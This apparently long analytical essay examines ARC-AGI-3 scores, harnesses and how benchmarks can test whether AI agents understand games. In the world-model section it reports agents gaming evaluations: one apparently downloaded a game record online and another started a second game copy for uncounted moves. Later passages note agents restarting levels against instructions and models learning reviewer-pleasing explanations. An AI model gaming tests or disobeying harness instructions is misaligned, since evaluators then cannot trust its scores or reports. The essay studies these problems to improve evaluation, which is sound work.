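When Sol did badly in July, OpenAI examined its attempts and found that it was losing information in two ways. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol could see its past moves and some brief notes but not the reasoning behind them. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. One frame has 4,096 cells, so at most about 42 frames would fit. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* adds up the human baselines for the public games, which average about 94 actions per level. An agent playing at that pace would lose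 the record of the start of an average level before finishing it.

Sol chooses each move using only a few notes and about the last forty images of the board.

The adapter fixes both problems. It passes the model's reasoning on to the next turn, in a form that the model can use but ARC Prize can't read. When the conversation gets too long, it summarises the older part, which OpenAI calls compaction, instead of deleting it. With both settings, Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, up from 13.3%, and wrote about a sixth as much text. It also finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Sol's earlier score was therefore low largely because it kept losing its reasoning and the older parts of the conversation.

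OpenAI had an interest in this result, but François Chollet, the benchmark's creator, largely accepted it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general-purpose settings fair if they are available to every customer, but not a harness built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format. He acknowledged that comparisons are less even when each developer uses different settings, but accepted this as long as the settings and costs are public. The Decoder also raises the possibility that Anthropic's models already had features in the official tests that OpenAI's lacked. If so, Opus 5's lead over Sol in July was partly due to a difference in memory.

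The adapter contains no advice about the games, and everything it passes on comes from the model's own earlier work. The 99.9% score is therefore better evidence of whether Astra can understand these games than the 62.7% score. The lower score is more useful for comparing models under the same conditions, including how well they choose what to write down when they will forget everything else.

Memory doesn't explain the whole rise, either. Sol scored 38.3% on the public games with its reasoning retained and its history summarised, while Astra scored 99.9% on the harder hidden games. The setups may differ in detail, but a gap this large is good evidence that the model itself improved.

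Some harnesses supply strategies as well as memory. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried them on games the researchers had not seen. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% on a variant of the game tr87 without a harness and 97.1% with one of these. On bp35, it scored 0% both ways. The tr87 result shows that a model can score zero on a game even though it can read the grid and play almost perfectly with the right help. But people wrote the strategies in the harness, so the 97.1% partly measures their insight. The bp35 result shows that a harness that greatly raises the score on one game may not help on another, because the model lacks something the harness doesn't provide.

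NVIDIA (2026) similarly reports that its AVO agent system raised Claude Opus 5's score from 30% to 100%. The 30% is from the hidden games, but outside developers can normally run only the public ones, so the two figures probably come from different games.

### Near-perfect scores without private reasoning

Developers let users set how much a model reasons before it replies. ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of this "reasoning effort":

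| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort hardly mattered with the adapter. Constantin notes that Astra using the adapter with no reasoning effort scored 34 points higher than Astra using the standard harness at maximum effort.

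The "none" setting turns off only the private reasoning that comes before a reply. Astra can still think in the reply, and the adapter keeps that text too. Its 96.7% at this setting therefore doesn't show that it can win nearly all the games without reasoning. If it could, that would be a reason to doubt that the games demand much thought, because Astra might be relying on habits from training, as a practised player does.

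The standard-harness results suggest that Astra did this. It scored 35.2% with effort set to "none" and only 17.5% at "low", which would be strange if the setting only controlled how much it thought. With private reasoning off, Astra probably reasoned in its visible replies, which the harness carried forward, whereas at low effort it did some of this reasoning in private and the harness discarded it. ARC Prize does not explain the reversal, but comparing the length of the replies at the two settings would be a simple way to check this explanation. The "none" run with the adapter cost $23,457, about $4,600 more than the run that scored 99.9%, so Astra was not succeeding with much less computation.

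### What Astra's replays contain

ARC Prize's best evidence that Astra understood the games is Astra's notes, which used a shorthand it invented for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the length and direction of coloured parts, one note reads "rotate=(49,18)", meaning that clicking on that cell turns something. Another note, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", is a plan that lists changes to the parts in order, with 8 and 10 standing for colours. In wa30, Astra recorded the turn, the player's position, which way the player faced and whether it was carrying anything.

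In the spring, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 often noticed what an action did without working out what it was for. Astra's notes go further by combining the effects of several controls into a plan for reaching a goal. If such a plan works the first time, the notes must have been right about whatever it depended on. They probably also guided Astra's moves. ARC Prize says that Astra chose which notes to carry forward, as agents do under the standard harness, where they have no other record of their earlier thinking.

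At maximum effort with the adapter, Astra also used an average of 51.7% fewer actions per level than the human baseline, and it used fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels.

However, the notes and the action counts seem to come from different runs. The readable notes appear to come from the standard harness, on which Astra scored at most 62.7%. Astra's reasoning was hidden in the adapter runs, which produced the near-perfect scores. Astra may well think in much the same way in both setups, but reviewers can't check this for the most important wins. The quoted notes also come from public games, and ARC Prize chose them for their precision and doesn't say how many of Astra's notes were wrong.

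In a third setup, called PRO-LONG, Astra could write and run code. In tu93, a maze game with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes. As new rules appeared, it added programs to handle combat and moving patrols, and it wrote sync_state.py to compare its predictions with what happened. ARC Prize treats these runs as evidence about the model and its tools together, since the people it tested had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad.

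Some sceptics of language models were impressed. The psychologist Gary Marcus, who has argued for years that AI systems need symbolic world models, responded in a post called "Hot take on GPT-6 Astra". In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the Physics Forums user gleem quotes Marcus as saying that multiple reports suggest "a genuine advance" and that Astra's use of symbolic world models is "extraordinarily vindicating". According to gleem, Marcus still needs to see more. The evidence doesn't include any measure of how robust Astra's models are, meaning how well they would work despite noise, misleading observations or rules that change without warning.

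### Closed games and possible practice

ARC-AGI-3 doesn't test that kind of robustness. ARC Prize acknowledges that its games are deterministic and closed-ended, with fixed rules and goals, and don't represent the complexity of the real world. In a deterministic game, a surprising result always means that the agent's theory is wrong or incomplete, so the agent never has to decide whether it was just bad luck. A game's rules also fit into a short program, so an agent can write them down completely and exactly, which nobody can do for an office or a hospital.

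Some evidence suggests that success on these games doesn't carry over to ordinary work. Hong reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the six, had scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3. The result shows that a perfect score on the games is a poor guide to performance on less tidy tasks, but it isn't evidence that Astra misunderstood the games.

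Astra may also have trained on tasks like those in the benchmark. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could train a model for a benchmark without seeing the hidden tasks. The developer has a model invent and solve similar tasks, checks the solutions automatically, trains the model on the reasoning that worked, and repeats this up to millions of times. The foundation believes that something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, whether or not developers intended it. Its evidence is that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, given grids of numbers, called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt had mentioned neither ARC nor the colours.

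The same method could work for ARC-AGI-3, because each game automatically checks solutions and signals when the player completes a level. ARC Prize's report on Astra contains no evidence for or against this.

Practice on similar games can weaken a high score as evidence of understanding, but how much depends on which concept we think the score reflects. The concept could be the rules of each game. Practice on thousands of similar games might teach an agent that a shrinking bar is often a step counter, or that a click may switch characters, but the agent would still have to find out how a hidden game works. Winning all the levels would still be good evidence that it had. The concept could instead be a general ability to make sense of unfamiliar things, which is what the designers want to measure. Heavy practice would make the score much weaker evidence of that ability. Someone who has played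 video games for years may master and fully understand a new one in minutes, but we wouldn't expect them to learn contract law as fast.

### Whether agents need an explicit world model

Sergey Rodionov ran two studies of agents that write their account of a game as a program. In the first, *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, the agent checked its program against everything it had observed, simplified the program, and used it to plan. If the agent used the supplied tool to carry out a plan, the tool stopped as soon as a real frame differed from the predicted one.

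On the public games, this agent scored 41.29% with GPT-5.4 and 58.12% with GPT-5.5. In ARC Prize's spring test on the harder hidden games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43%. With Rodionov's harness, GPT-5.5 finished all five games from which ARC Prize took its detailed examples of failure, including ka59, where Opus 4.7 had won the first level on a false theory and then got stuck. Most of those examples were about Opus, so this doesn't show that the harness corrected the same mistakes. But it does show that a model from the spring test could finish these games when it was able to save and test its work.

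The results varied a lot. On one game, GPT-5.4 scored 100% while the stronger GPT-5.5 scored 57.8%. Rodionov suggests that the agent sometimes commits to a wrong model too early and then keeps refining it, which can make the model more precise without correcting the error.

Rodionov also found that agents had exploited earlier versions of the harness. In one run, an agent using GPT-5.5 appears to have downloaded a record of the game from the internet. Another agent, using GPT-5.4, seems to have started a second copy of its game, where it could try moves that didn't count. Rodionov discarded the results from those versions, hid the benchmark's name and blocked internet access.

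The second study, *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification*, tested which parts of the design mattered. It compared four versions of a simpler agent, each adding something to the one before:

1. *Text*: the agent keeps a written description of the game.
2. *Program*: it must also maintain a working program of the game.
3. *Simplification*: the controller regularly prompts it to simplify that program.
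4. *Verification*: it also gets templates and tools for checking that the program reproduces every recorded frame, cell by cell.

Each version played all 25 public games once at each setting:

| Model and effort | Text | Program | Simplification | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.2% | 33.5% | 30.6% | 39.2% |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.7% | 44.7% | 53.1% | 53.7% |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.9% | 51.2% | 58.4% | 65.6% |
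| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.5% | 69.7% | 73.1% | 74.8% |

Having to maintain a program lowered the score in three of the four settings. The fourth version always came first, but one unlucky game can easily change an average. In the bottom row, the verification agent scored 4.76% on the game r11l, where the simplification agent scored 100%. If the verification agent had also scored 100%, its average would have risen by 3.8 points, more than its lead over the text version. The fourth version's consistent first place is better evidence than any single gap. If all four versions were equally good, one chosen in advance would have a 1 in 256 chance of coming first in every setting.

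With GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort, the text and verification agents both finished all 183 public levels. The text agent used 41% fewer actions in total than the human baseline, and the verification agent used 55% fewer. The verification agent used more than three times as many tokens as the text agent, weighted by price. So an agent can learn these games efficiently without maintaining a program of them.

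The study tested only whether it helps to require a lasting program. It doesn't show that an agent can manage without a world model, because a written description is also a model of the game, and an agent that uses 41% fewer actions than successful people must be predicting much of what will happen. It also doesn't show that code is unnecessary, since all four agents could run Python and the text agent could write a small program at any time.

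A comparison with OpenAI's results suggests that such tools mattered a great deal to Sol. These are its scores on the same public games at maximum effort:

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Reasoning retained and history summarised | 38.3% |
| Coding agent with a written description | 96.0% |
| Coding agent with a verified program | 98.8% |

Zeng and colleagues got a similar score of 95.35% from Sol with their Schema harness, after rerunning the games on which it had scored low. Sol may have seen material about the public games in training, since OpenAI released Sol after the games came out, but that applies equally to every row. The biggest gain came with a coding agent's files, tools and prompts. Astra didn't have PRO-LONG's code sandbox and still scored higher on the hidden games than any of these, so it could apparently do in its own reasoning what Sol had needed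 programs to do.

A program is also useful to evaluators because they can run it on situations the agent never met, whereas passing the verification test shows only that the program fits past observations.

### What agents carry from one level to the next

*Tracing the Thoughts of a Coding Agent Playing ARC-AGI-3* (Wu, Passenger and Song, 2026) examines what happens to an agent's knowledge when the level changes. The agent could keep information between turns only by writing it to files, and the harness recorded every action and observation in a log that the agent could search. The researchers could therefore trace each belief from the file where it first appeared to the point where the agent corrected or dropped it.

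Three of the seven runs on the public games used Claude Opus 5, one used Opus 4.7, and three used Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model. The Opus 5 runs scored between 96.87% and 99.95%, the Opus 4.7 run scored 46.82%, and the Qwen runs scored under 9%. Across all seven runs, the agents moved from one level to the next 689 times.

When the agents moved to a new level, they abandoned 74% of the 2,319 scripts they had written before it, rewrote 23%, and reused only about 3%, either directly or by copying parts. According to Wu and colleagues, the agents kept the general rules and dropped what was specific to the old level. In the game su15, for example, one agent wrote a simulator for level 5 and a new version for level 6. It kept five functions that described how the game works and replaced four that described the player's disc, the units chasing the disc, the other pieces and how to win.

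This is how an agent would behave if it had separated the game's rules from the details of a level. But the weakest agents, the Qwen runs, abandoned 84% to 100% of their scripts, compared with 60% to 74% for Opus 5, so abandoning scripts is not in itself a sign of understanding. The agent also has to keep the right part, and only the Opus 5 runs reused any code from one level in another. The su15 case shows a clean split between rules and level details, but the overall counts don't show how often the agents made that split correctly.

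The agents' notes were less orderly, because the agents added corrections without deleting the claims they were correcting. In wa30, an agent first described the player as taking up two cells, then announced a "KEY MECHANIC CORRECTION" to one cell, and 80 actions later went back to two. All three statements stayed in the file, and none was marked as withdrawn. A reviewer who quoted a single line from these notes could easily credit the agent with a belief it had given up, or miss one it still held. Any short extract from Astra's notes could mislead in the same way.

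The worst mistakes came from treating something true of one level as a rule of the whole game. In m0r0, the player brings two markers together, and the direction that does this reverses at level 5 and again at level 6. All three Opus 5 runs wrongly kept the level 4 direction at level 5. Two then rewrote their programs to set the direction separately for each level. At level 6 they tried both directions and found the right one within a few actions. The third run only changed the stored direction, so it made the same mistake at level 6 and had to change it back.

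The two runs that added a setting had learned that the direction could change, while the third had learned only the current direction. Yet the third run had the highest score of the seven, 99.95%, and cleared every level of every game. A few wasted actions lower an RHAE score only slightly, so an agent can score almost perfectly and still miss part of how a game works.

Qwen made the opposite change in tu93. Its program for the second level had a more general rule that let the distance of a move vary, but when it rewrote the program for the third level, it fixed the distance at two cells.

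### Which signs of understanding the evidence covers

The four signs of understanding are transfer to varied cases, prediction, response to counterfactual changes, and correct explanation. The 2026 results provide much more evidence about some of these signs than others.

*Transfer* within the games is well supported. Failing only the last level of a ten-level game would lower the overall score by about 0.33 points, and failing the last level of a shorter game would lower it more. Astra's score of 99.9% therefore means it finished essentially every level of all 55 hidden games. Coincidence can't plausibly explain that many wins. Epoch AI's results give little reason to assume transfer to anything outside this format.

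The evidence for *prediction* is also strong. Astra could hardly have used half as many actions as humans across long levels without knowing what most of its actions would do. In tu93, it compared its predictions with the results. This evidence holds even if Astra trained on similar games, because an agent that predicts correctly has an accurate model of the game, however it acquired that model.

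*Correct explanation* has only partial support. Astra's notes contain accurate rules and usable plans, but they are selected examples from public games. In the October study of winning runs, earlier agents never visibly corrected about one in four of the false beliefs they stated. A comparable count for Astra would show whether its explanations are as good as its play.

The evidence is weakest for *counterfactual changes*. None of these studies changed one rule of a game and left everything else alone. Moving to a new level comes closest, but the designers usually change the layout and objects too, so a success doesn't show which change the agent responded to. In m0r0, where the direction of a control reversed, all three Opus 5 runs at first played by the old rule. They had the log and their own programs to help them recover. Astra's score doesn't show how quickly Astra would notice such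 a change, or whether it would revise only the part of its model that had become false.

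## Designing tests whose results say more about understanding

To find out how Astra would respond to a change in one rule of a game, someone would have to change only that rule and let Astra play. We would learn more from this than from another unaltered game, because an agent relying on habit or memory would be less likely to pass. Most improvements to a test likewise make an agent less likely to pass without understanding the concept, while a few remove unrelated obstacles that could make an agent fail despite understanding it.

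### Moving the coin

In the video game CoinRun, the player starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on many different levels, but always put the coin at the right-hand end. The agents were rewarded only for reaching the coin, and they learned to reach it reliably. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged the enemies skilfully, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

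In the training levels, "get the coin" and "run to the right" lead to the same moves. Moving the coin makes the two goals call for different moves, and an agent that has learned to get the coin can still reach it.

An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes run into it by accident, so Langosco and colleagues also measured how often an agent would touch a coin it couldn't see. In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), an agent also trained with the coin on the right got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The small difference could come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so its score may not reflect even partial understanding.

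If an agent without the concept collects the coin in 55.5% of levels where it has been moved, one success is at most 1.8 times as likely with the concept as without it. Ten successes in a row would be up to about 360 times as likely, if the levels are independent. A designer could get equally strong evidence from fewer levels by putting the coin where a player running right would never touch it.

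The failure was easy to train away. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which agents trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could then find them anywhere in the level. This kind of training does not invalidate the test, because it teaches the agent to go to the coin.

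It may be unfair to blame the original agents, since nothing in their training showed that the coin mattered more than the right-hand wall. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem 89% of the time. Its training had not shown whether colour or shape mattered, so neither choice was a mistake. A varied test shows which rule an agent follows, but failing it counts against the agent's understanding only if the agent had enough evidence to find the intended rule.

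### Changing the details for current models

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on current language models in *Learn2Play Bench*. They wrote 20 text games with unfamiliar hidden rules, some of which defy common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted, but working hard does not. An agent plays each game several times and can use what it learned from earlier attempts.

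For ten of the games, the researchers compared two versions. In one, the game is the same at every attempt, so the agent can improve by remembering which moves worked. In the other, the characters, objects or layout change between attempts while the underlying rule stays the same. The table shows how many points, on a normalised scale, seven models gained per attempt with the same harness.

| Model | Same game each time | Details change |
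|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 4.50 | 2.76 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.49 | 2.34 |
| Kimi K3 | 4.19 | 3.31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 3.16 | 3.57 |

Sonnet 5 improved fastest when the game stayed the same, but second slowest when the details changed. Qwen 3.8 Max improved slowest when the game stayed the same and fastest when the details changed. Someone who tested only repeated games would have ranked the models in almost the reverse order of how well their learning carries over.

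The logs help explain this. In a game about pleasing a series of bosses, Opus 5 applied a rule it had learned from earlier bosses to new ones, while Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash tested each new boss's preferences from scratch. Some agents chose the same position on a menu again after the menu had changed.

Small differences in the table mean little, because the researchers planned only three trials per game, and there is no obvious reason why Qwen should learn faster when the details change. The rate of improvement is also an awkward measure, because an agent that plays well from the start has little room to improve. The results also depend on the harness. GPT-5.6 Sol improved about equally fast in both versions when it used Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness.

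Li and colleagues had to design each game so that its details could change without affecting the rule, and run every model on both versions. Some variations take much less work. *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT* (2026) describes a small program that sits between an agent and an existing benchmark and renames the actions. The agent sees only the new names, and the program translates its choices back before passing them on. If the agent uses an old name, it gets an error. The tasks don't change, so an agent that does much worse with the new names was probably relying on the familiar ones.

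A good test includes both changes that should affect the agent's action and changes that should not, because an agent that ignores everything new will pass a test with only the second kind. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026) uses both kinds, in pairs of situations that differ only in the last thing the agent observed. In the game with coloured doors, for example, repainting the door should change which block the agent fetches, but repainting the floor should not.

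*AdaExploreBench* (2026) changes a hidden rule during the test, for example by reversing the direction of an effect. The agent has to notice that its old rule no longer works and replace it. *AdaExploreBench* concludes that current agents still have limited ability to do this. Adding such changes to ARC-AGI-3 would provide the evidence about counterfactual changes that Astra's score lacks, although the foundation would have to test the altered games on people again.

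With all these methods, designers can block only the shortcuts they think of. They can use the rules that models state to decide which puzzles to check for others. In an appendix, Beger and colleagues report that about 30% of the rules that fitted the demonstrations on text puzzles were unintended, but the figure was 71% for puzzles about which object is on top of a stack. New variants of the stack puzzles would therefore be especially useful.

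### How much a second pass adds

The value of a variant depends on which agents fail it. Suppose 100 agents have the concept and 100 don't. On the original test, 95 of the agents with the concept pass, and 50 of those without it pass by using a shortcut. Since 95 of the 145 agents that pass have the concept, a pass should give us about 66% confidence that an agent has it.

The agents that passed now take a variant that blocks the shortcut. Agents with the concept again pass 95% of the time, but the others pass only 10% of the time. About 90 of the 95 pass, along with 5 of the 50, and our confidence rises to 95%. We can get the same result by multiplying the odds by the diagnostic value of each pass:

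**Odds after both passes = 1 × (0.95 / 0.5) × (0.95 / 0.1) ≈ 18 to 1, or 95%**

Multiplying like this assumes that the two results are independent once we know whether an agent has the concept. Among agents without it, those that passed the original must be no more likely than the rest to pass the variant. This is often false. Suppose that, of 100 agents without the concept, the ten that can pass the variant use a trick that works on both tests. All ten would then be among the 50 that passed the original, so ten would pass both tests instead of five, and our confidence would be 90%.

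If 10% is the right figure for all agents without the concept, 90% is as low as dependence among them can bring our confidence. But the designer may have misjudged the shortcut, and the variant may not block it at all:

| Chance that an agent without the concept passes the variant after passing the original | Confidence after both passes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 95% |
| 20% | 90% |
| 50% | 78% |
| 95% | 66% |

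In the last row, the variant is another item of the same kind, so it adds no evidence. A benchmark with a thousand items may therefore provide little more evidence than one with ten if the same shortcut works on every item.

A failure on the variant can be even more informative than a pass. With the original figures, it would lower our confidence that the agent has the concept from 66% to about 10%. That drop assumes that agents with the concept nearly always pass. If the variant were so awkward that only 40% of those agents passed, a failure would lower our confidence only to 56%.

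### Giving agents with the concept a fair chance

One way to estimate how often agents that understand the concept would pass is to tell an agent the rules and see whether it can win. *DiG-bench* (2026), a set of games about discovering hidden rules, does this. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed to beat one game even when it was given the correct rules. Its failure on that game without the rules is poor evidence that it couldn't discover them, because it would probably have failed even if it had.

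*DiG-bench* also describes text versions of five public ARC-AGI-3 games, which its designers made to see how much of the difficulty came from visual and spatial reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro cleared every level of all five, whereas its official ARC-AGI-3 score at launch was 0.40%. The two results are not directly comparable, because the official games are hidden and harder, the official score penalises extra actions, and some of the spatial logic could not be reproduced in text. Still, the result suggests that the model could work out rules of this kind in a format that suited it.

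Translating a game into text can also give away part of the answer. A grid contains only coloured cells, and the player has to decide which of them form an object. If the text version mentions "a block", the player no longer has to work that out.

The ARC Prize Foundation removed a different kind of obstacle for people by fixing unclear parts of its games. *ARC-AGI-3* explains that when too few testers could finish a game, the designers looked for levels where many had stopped and watched replays of them getting stuck. The fixes made a person who could work out the rules more likely to win, without making random play any more effective.

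### Tasks that developers could not have practised

Keeping test items secret does not stop a developer from training a model on a huge number of imitations. If the designers draw the public and private tasks from the same pool, the developer can imitate the public ones, and most private tasks will then resemble something the model has already practised. The model will have much less to work out during the test, so it is much more likely to pass even if it has little ability to learn new rules.

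Gemini 3 Deep Think used ARC's colour code without having been told it, which is evidence that something like this happened to the earlier ARC benchmarks. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they can't tell whether this kind of overfitting was accidental or intentional, or how much it helps models.

Gemini's remark is strong evidence that it had trained on ARC material. A model that matched ten colours to ten digits at random would get both 3 and 6 right only once in 90 tries, and a model that had never seen ARC would have little reason to treat the digits as colours. The remark is much weaker evidence that Gemini had trained on millions of imitations, because ARC puzzles have been public since 2019 and a model could learn the colours from web pages about them. The remark also doesn't show that Gemini had seen that particular puzzle.

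The foundation responded by making the private games of ARC-AGI-3 different from the public ones. It also made most of the games private, with more than four for every public one, whereas ARC-AGI-2 had about ten public tasks for every private one. Training on imitations of the public games will therefore cover less of the private set.

This protection takes a lot of work. The designers tested 414 candidate games on 486 people, who made 2,893 attempts and played for 428 hours in total, and only 135 games ended up in the benchmark. The difference between the public and private games also makes it harder to detect whether a model trained on the public ones. Normally, a model that does much better on public tasks than on private ones has probably trained on the public ones. Here the private games are also harder, so a gap could come from either training or difficulty. A small hidden set that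 matched the public games in difficulty and style would help separate the two causes.

The foundation also tries to exclude systems built specifically for its games from the official leaderboard. It can refuse to use a custom harness, but it has no comparable way to check what a developer trained a model on.

Li and colleagues reduce the value of prior knowledge differently, by using rules that contradict it. An agent that knows how offices work will expect hard work to lead to promotion, but in their game it doesn't. Familiarity with the setting is therefore misleading, so the agent is less likely to pass without learning the rules. This works only until the rules appear in training data, so designers would have to keep inventing new ones.

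### Asking what will happen and why

An agent may pass a new task while relying on a false theory of how it works. Wu and colleagues report that an early version of their agent won the first level of the ARC-AGI-3 game wa30 by treating some objects as "pushable boxes". The theory was wrong, and relying on it made the agent fail the second level. Opus 4.7 had done much the same in ka59, where it thought clicking moved its character, when clicking actually switched to another one.

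An evaluator could catch such mistakes by asking the agent a question between levels. In ka59, the evaluator could ask where each character will be after a certain click. An agent that thinks clicking teleports its character will expect the old position to be empty, while one that knows clicking switches characters will expect the first character to stay where it was. The question should not mention switching, because that would give away the answer.

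Asking an agent to make a prediction may lead it to notice its mistake. To avoid this, the evaluator can save a copy of the agent at the end of the level, question the copy and let the original continue. This is possible only if the harness can save everything the agent remembers, including any reasoning the developer keeps hidden.

Requiring predictions throughout a run has a larger effect. *Schema* (2026) describes an agent that has to write its theory as a program, so an evaluator could compare the program's predictions with what happened. This agent needed 279 actions to complete one level, while a version that described its theory in prose needed 1,219. A benchmark that required such programs would therefore partly measure how much writing them helps the agent.

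Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, built a whole benchmark out of questions about how environments work. An agent first explores one of 43 small grid worlds for as long as it likes, with no goal and no score. It then takes one of three tests:

- *Prediction*: it watches a partly hidden sequence and chooses what the hidden part of the last frame contains from six options.
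- *Change detection*: it plays a version in which a rule changes at some point, and has to say when.
- *Planning*: it has to bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

During exploration, the agent knows which kind of test is coming but not the details, so it can't just look for one winning sequence. People beat all five models, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on every type of test. In the prediction tests, the models often kept using a rule from exploration even after recognising that new observations contradicted it. The models also rarely restarted a world to repeat an experiment. Claude Sonnet 4 never did so in 31 of the 43 worlds, while people did so at least once in every world.

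The human score is higher than a typical participant's. Twenty people tried each problem, and Warrier and colleagues used the 80th-percentile result because they thought many low scores reflected a lack of effort. On a problem that is simply right or wrong, humans get full marks even if only about five of the 20 succeed, while each model had one attempt. The models are now old, so the study is more useful as a design than as a measure of current agents. Warrier and colleagues also found that the models' scores depended on the wording of the prompt, and they recommend testing several wordings.

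In *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?*, Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave agents tasks in text worlds, such as fetching objects and opening locked doors, and then asked them questions such as where an apple was or which key fitted a lock. They marked the answers automatically using the world's own data. GPT-5.1 completed 68.75% of the tasks and answered 50.23% of the questions correctly. Qwen3-32B completed only 34.38% of the tasks but answered 58.55% of the questions correctly.

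Some of this reversal may come from the scoring. If an agent never visited the kitchen, it couldn't know that the apple was there, so the correct answer becomes "not answerable". Agents therefore answer different quizzes depending on how much they explored, even though the rule seems fair. Under the published definition, an agent that stayed in the first room and called every question unanswerable could get a very high score. Reporting scores on the answerable questions separately, along with how many there were, would fix this. The study is still good evidence that an agent can succeed at tasks without knowing its environment well, because GPT-5.1 completed most of the tasks but got about half of the questions wrong.

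### Scoring the rule as well as the answer

Evaluators can also give credit only when both the answer and the method behind it are acceptable. Beger and colleagues did this for ConceptARC by asking models for a rule with every grid, and the share of o3's answers that looked like understanding fell considerably. This method is informative but laborious. They classified up to 5,760 rules by hand (480 tasks for each of 12 combinations of model and settings).

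Beger and colleagues also tried the simpler method of counting words associated with each concept, such as "inside" or "border". People used these words more often than models did for 13 of the 16 concepts, a result the researchers call preliminary. Word counts would make a poor score because a correct rule may use other words, and a model could easily learn to include the expected ones.

The same problem affects process scoring in general. If developers train models to earn credit for their explanations, the models may learn to write explanations that reviewers approve of, whether or not those explanations describe how they solved the task. Models without the concept would then be more likely to give correct explanations, so a correct explanation would be weaker evidence of understanding. Developers could cause this unintentionally just by choosing the model version with the best process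 score.

An evaluator could test an agent's rule by giving it to a separate solver that hasn't seen the demonstrations, along with several new grids. Ahn and colleagues mention a similar earlier study of ARC puzzles, called LARC, in which one person described how to solve a puzzle and another tried to solve it from the description alone. This test would catch vague rules that only sound right without penalizing unusual rules that work. The solver must not be good enough to guess the puzzle from a few hints, so the evaluator should also test it with deliberately vague or wrong rules.

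An agent that can state a rule that works may not have used that rule to reach its answers. To test whether it did, the evaluator can give the agent variants of the task where the stated rule and a likely shortcut lead to different answers, and check which answer the agent gives. An agent that states the intended rule but repeatedly gives the shortcut's answer gets no credit for its explanation.

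Evaluators can make some useful checks of the process without asking for an explanation. Ahn and colleagues recorded when people looked at the example grids and excluded solutions from those who never looked, since they could not have learned the rule from the examples. Evaluators could likewise exclude wins in which an agent never saw the evidence it needed, since these suggest luck, a leak or prior familiarity.

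### What to report with a score

A reader can judge a score only with some information about how the agent got it. A good report on an agent benchmark would include the following:

1. **Baselines.** Give the scores of an agent that acts at random and one that does nothing, on every version of the test. If there is an obvious shortcut, such as always running right, include an agent that uses it. An agent that has the rules in advance shows how high a score is possible for a system that doesn't need to discover them.
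2. **The human comparison.** Say which people it represents. Li and colleagues' highest human result, 84.3, comes from selecting the best of 21 to 30 players on each game, while the average player would score lower.
3. **The model and harness.** State the model version, reasoning effort, prompts, tools, memory, internet access and limits on actions. GPT-5.6 Sol's average best score on Li and colleagues' games rose from 57.0 to 74.3 when they replaced one general coding harness with Codex.
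4. **What carried over.** Say whether the agent kept anything between tasks and who could restart a level. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* gives a good example. Each game began with a new process and an empty workspace, and the controller normally restarted lost levels. The study also admits that agents sometimes restarted levels themselves despite instructions not to.
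5. **Possible practice.** Give the date when the tasks or similar ones became public, and say whether the developer trained on anything like them. If the developer won't answer, say so.
6. **Every run, by version.** Report original tasks and variants separately, with the number of runs and how much they differed. If the score is the best of several attempts, give the average as well.
7. **Replays of successes and failures.** Choose them at random, and publish the reviewers' criteria. If reviewers read 59 randomly chosen wins and find no exploit or false theory, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of wins contain one they would recognise. To bring that limit down to 1%, they would need to read about 300. A few impressive examples can't support either claim.
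8. **Scores with and without invalid runs.** Decide before testing what makes a run invalid, and search for exploits first with a tool such as BenchJack. Then publish the score under each way of treating the invalid runs.

The last item matters because there is more than one way to correct a score, and readers need the counts to see how the choice affects the result. Suppose an agent passes 70 of 100 runs, but ten of the passes relied on an exploit and a broken environment caused five of the failures. Counting the exploited passes as failures gives 60%. Leaving out all 15 invalid runs gives 60 out of 85, or 71%, which is higher than the original 70%. If the agent tends to cheat when it is stuck, leaving out the exploited runs also removes some of the tasks it found hardest.

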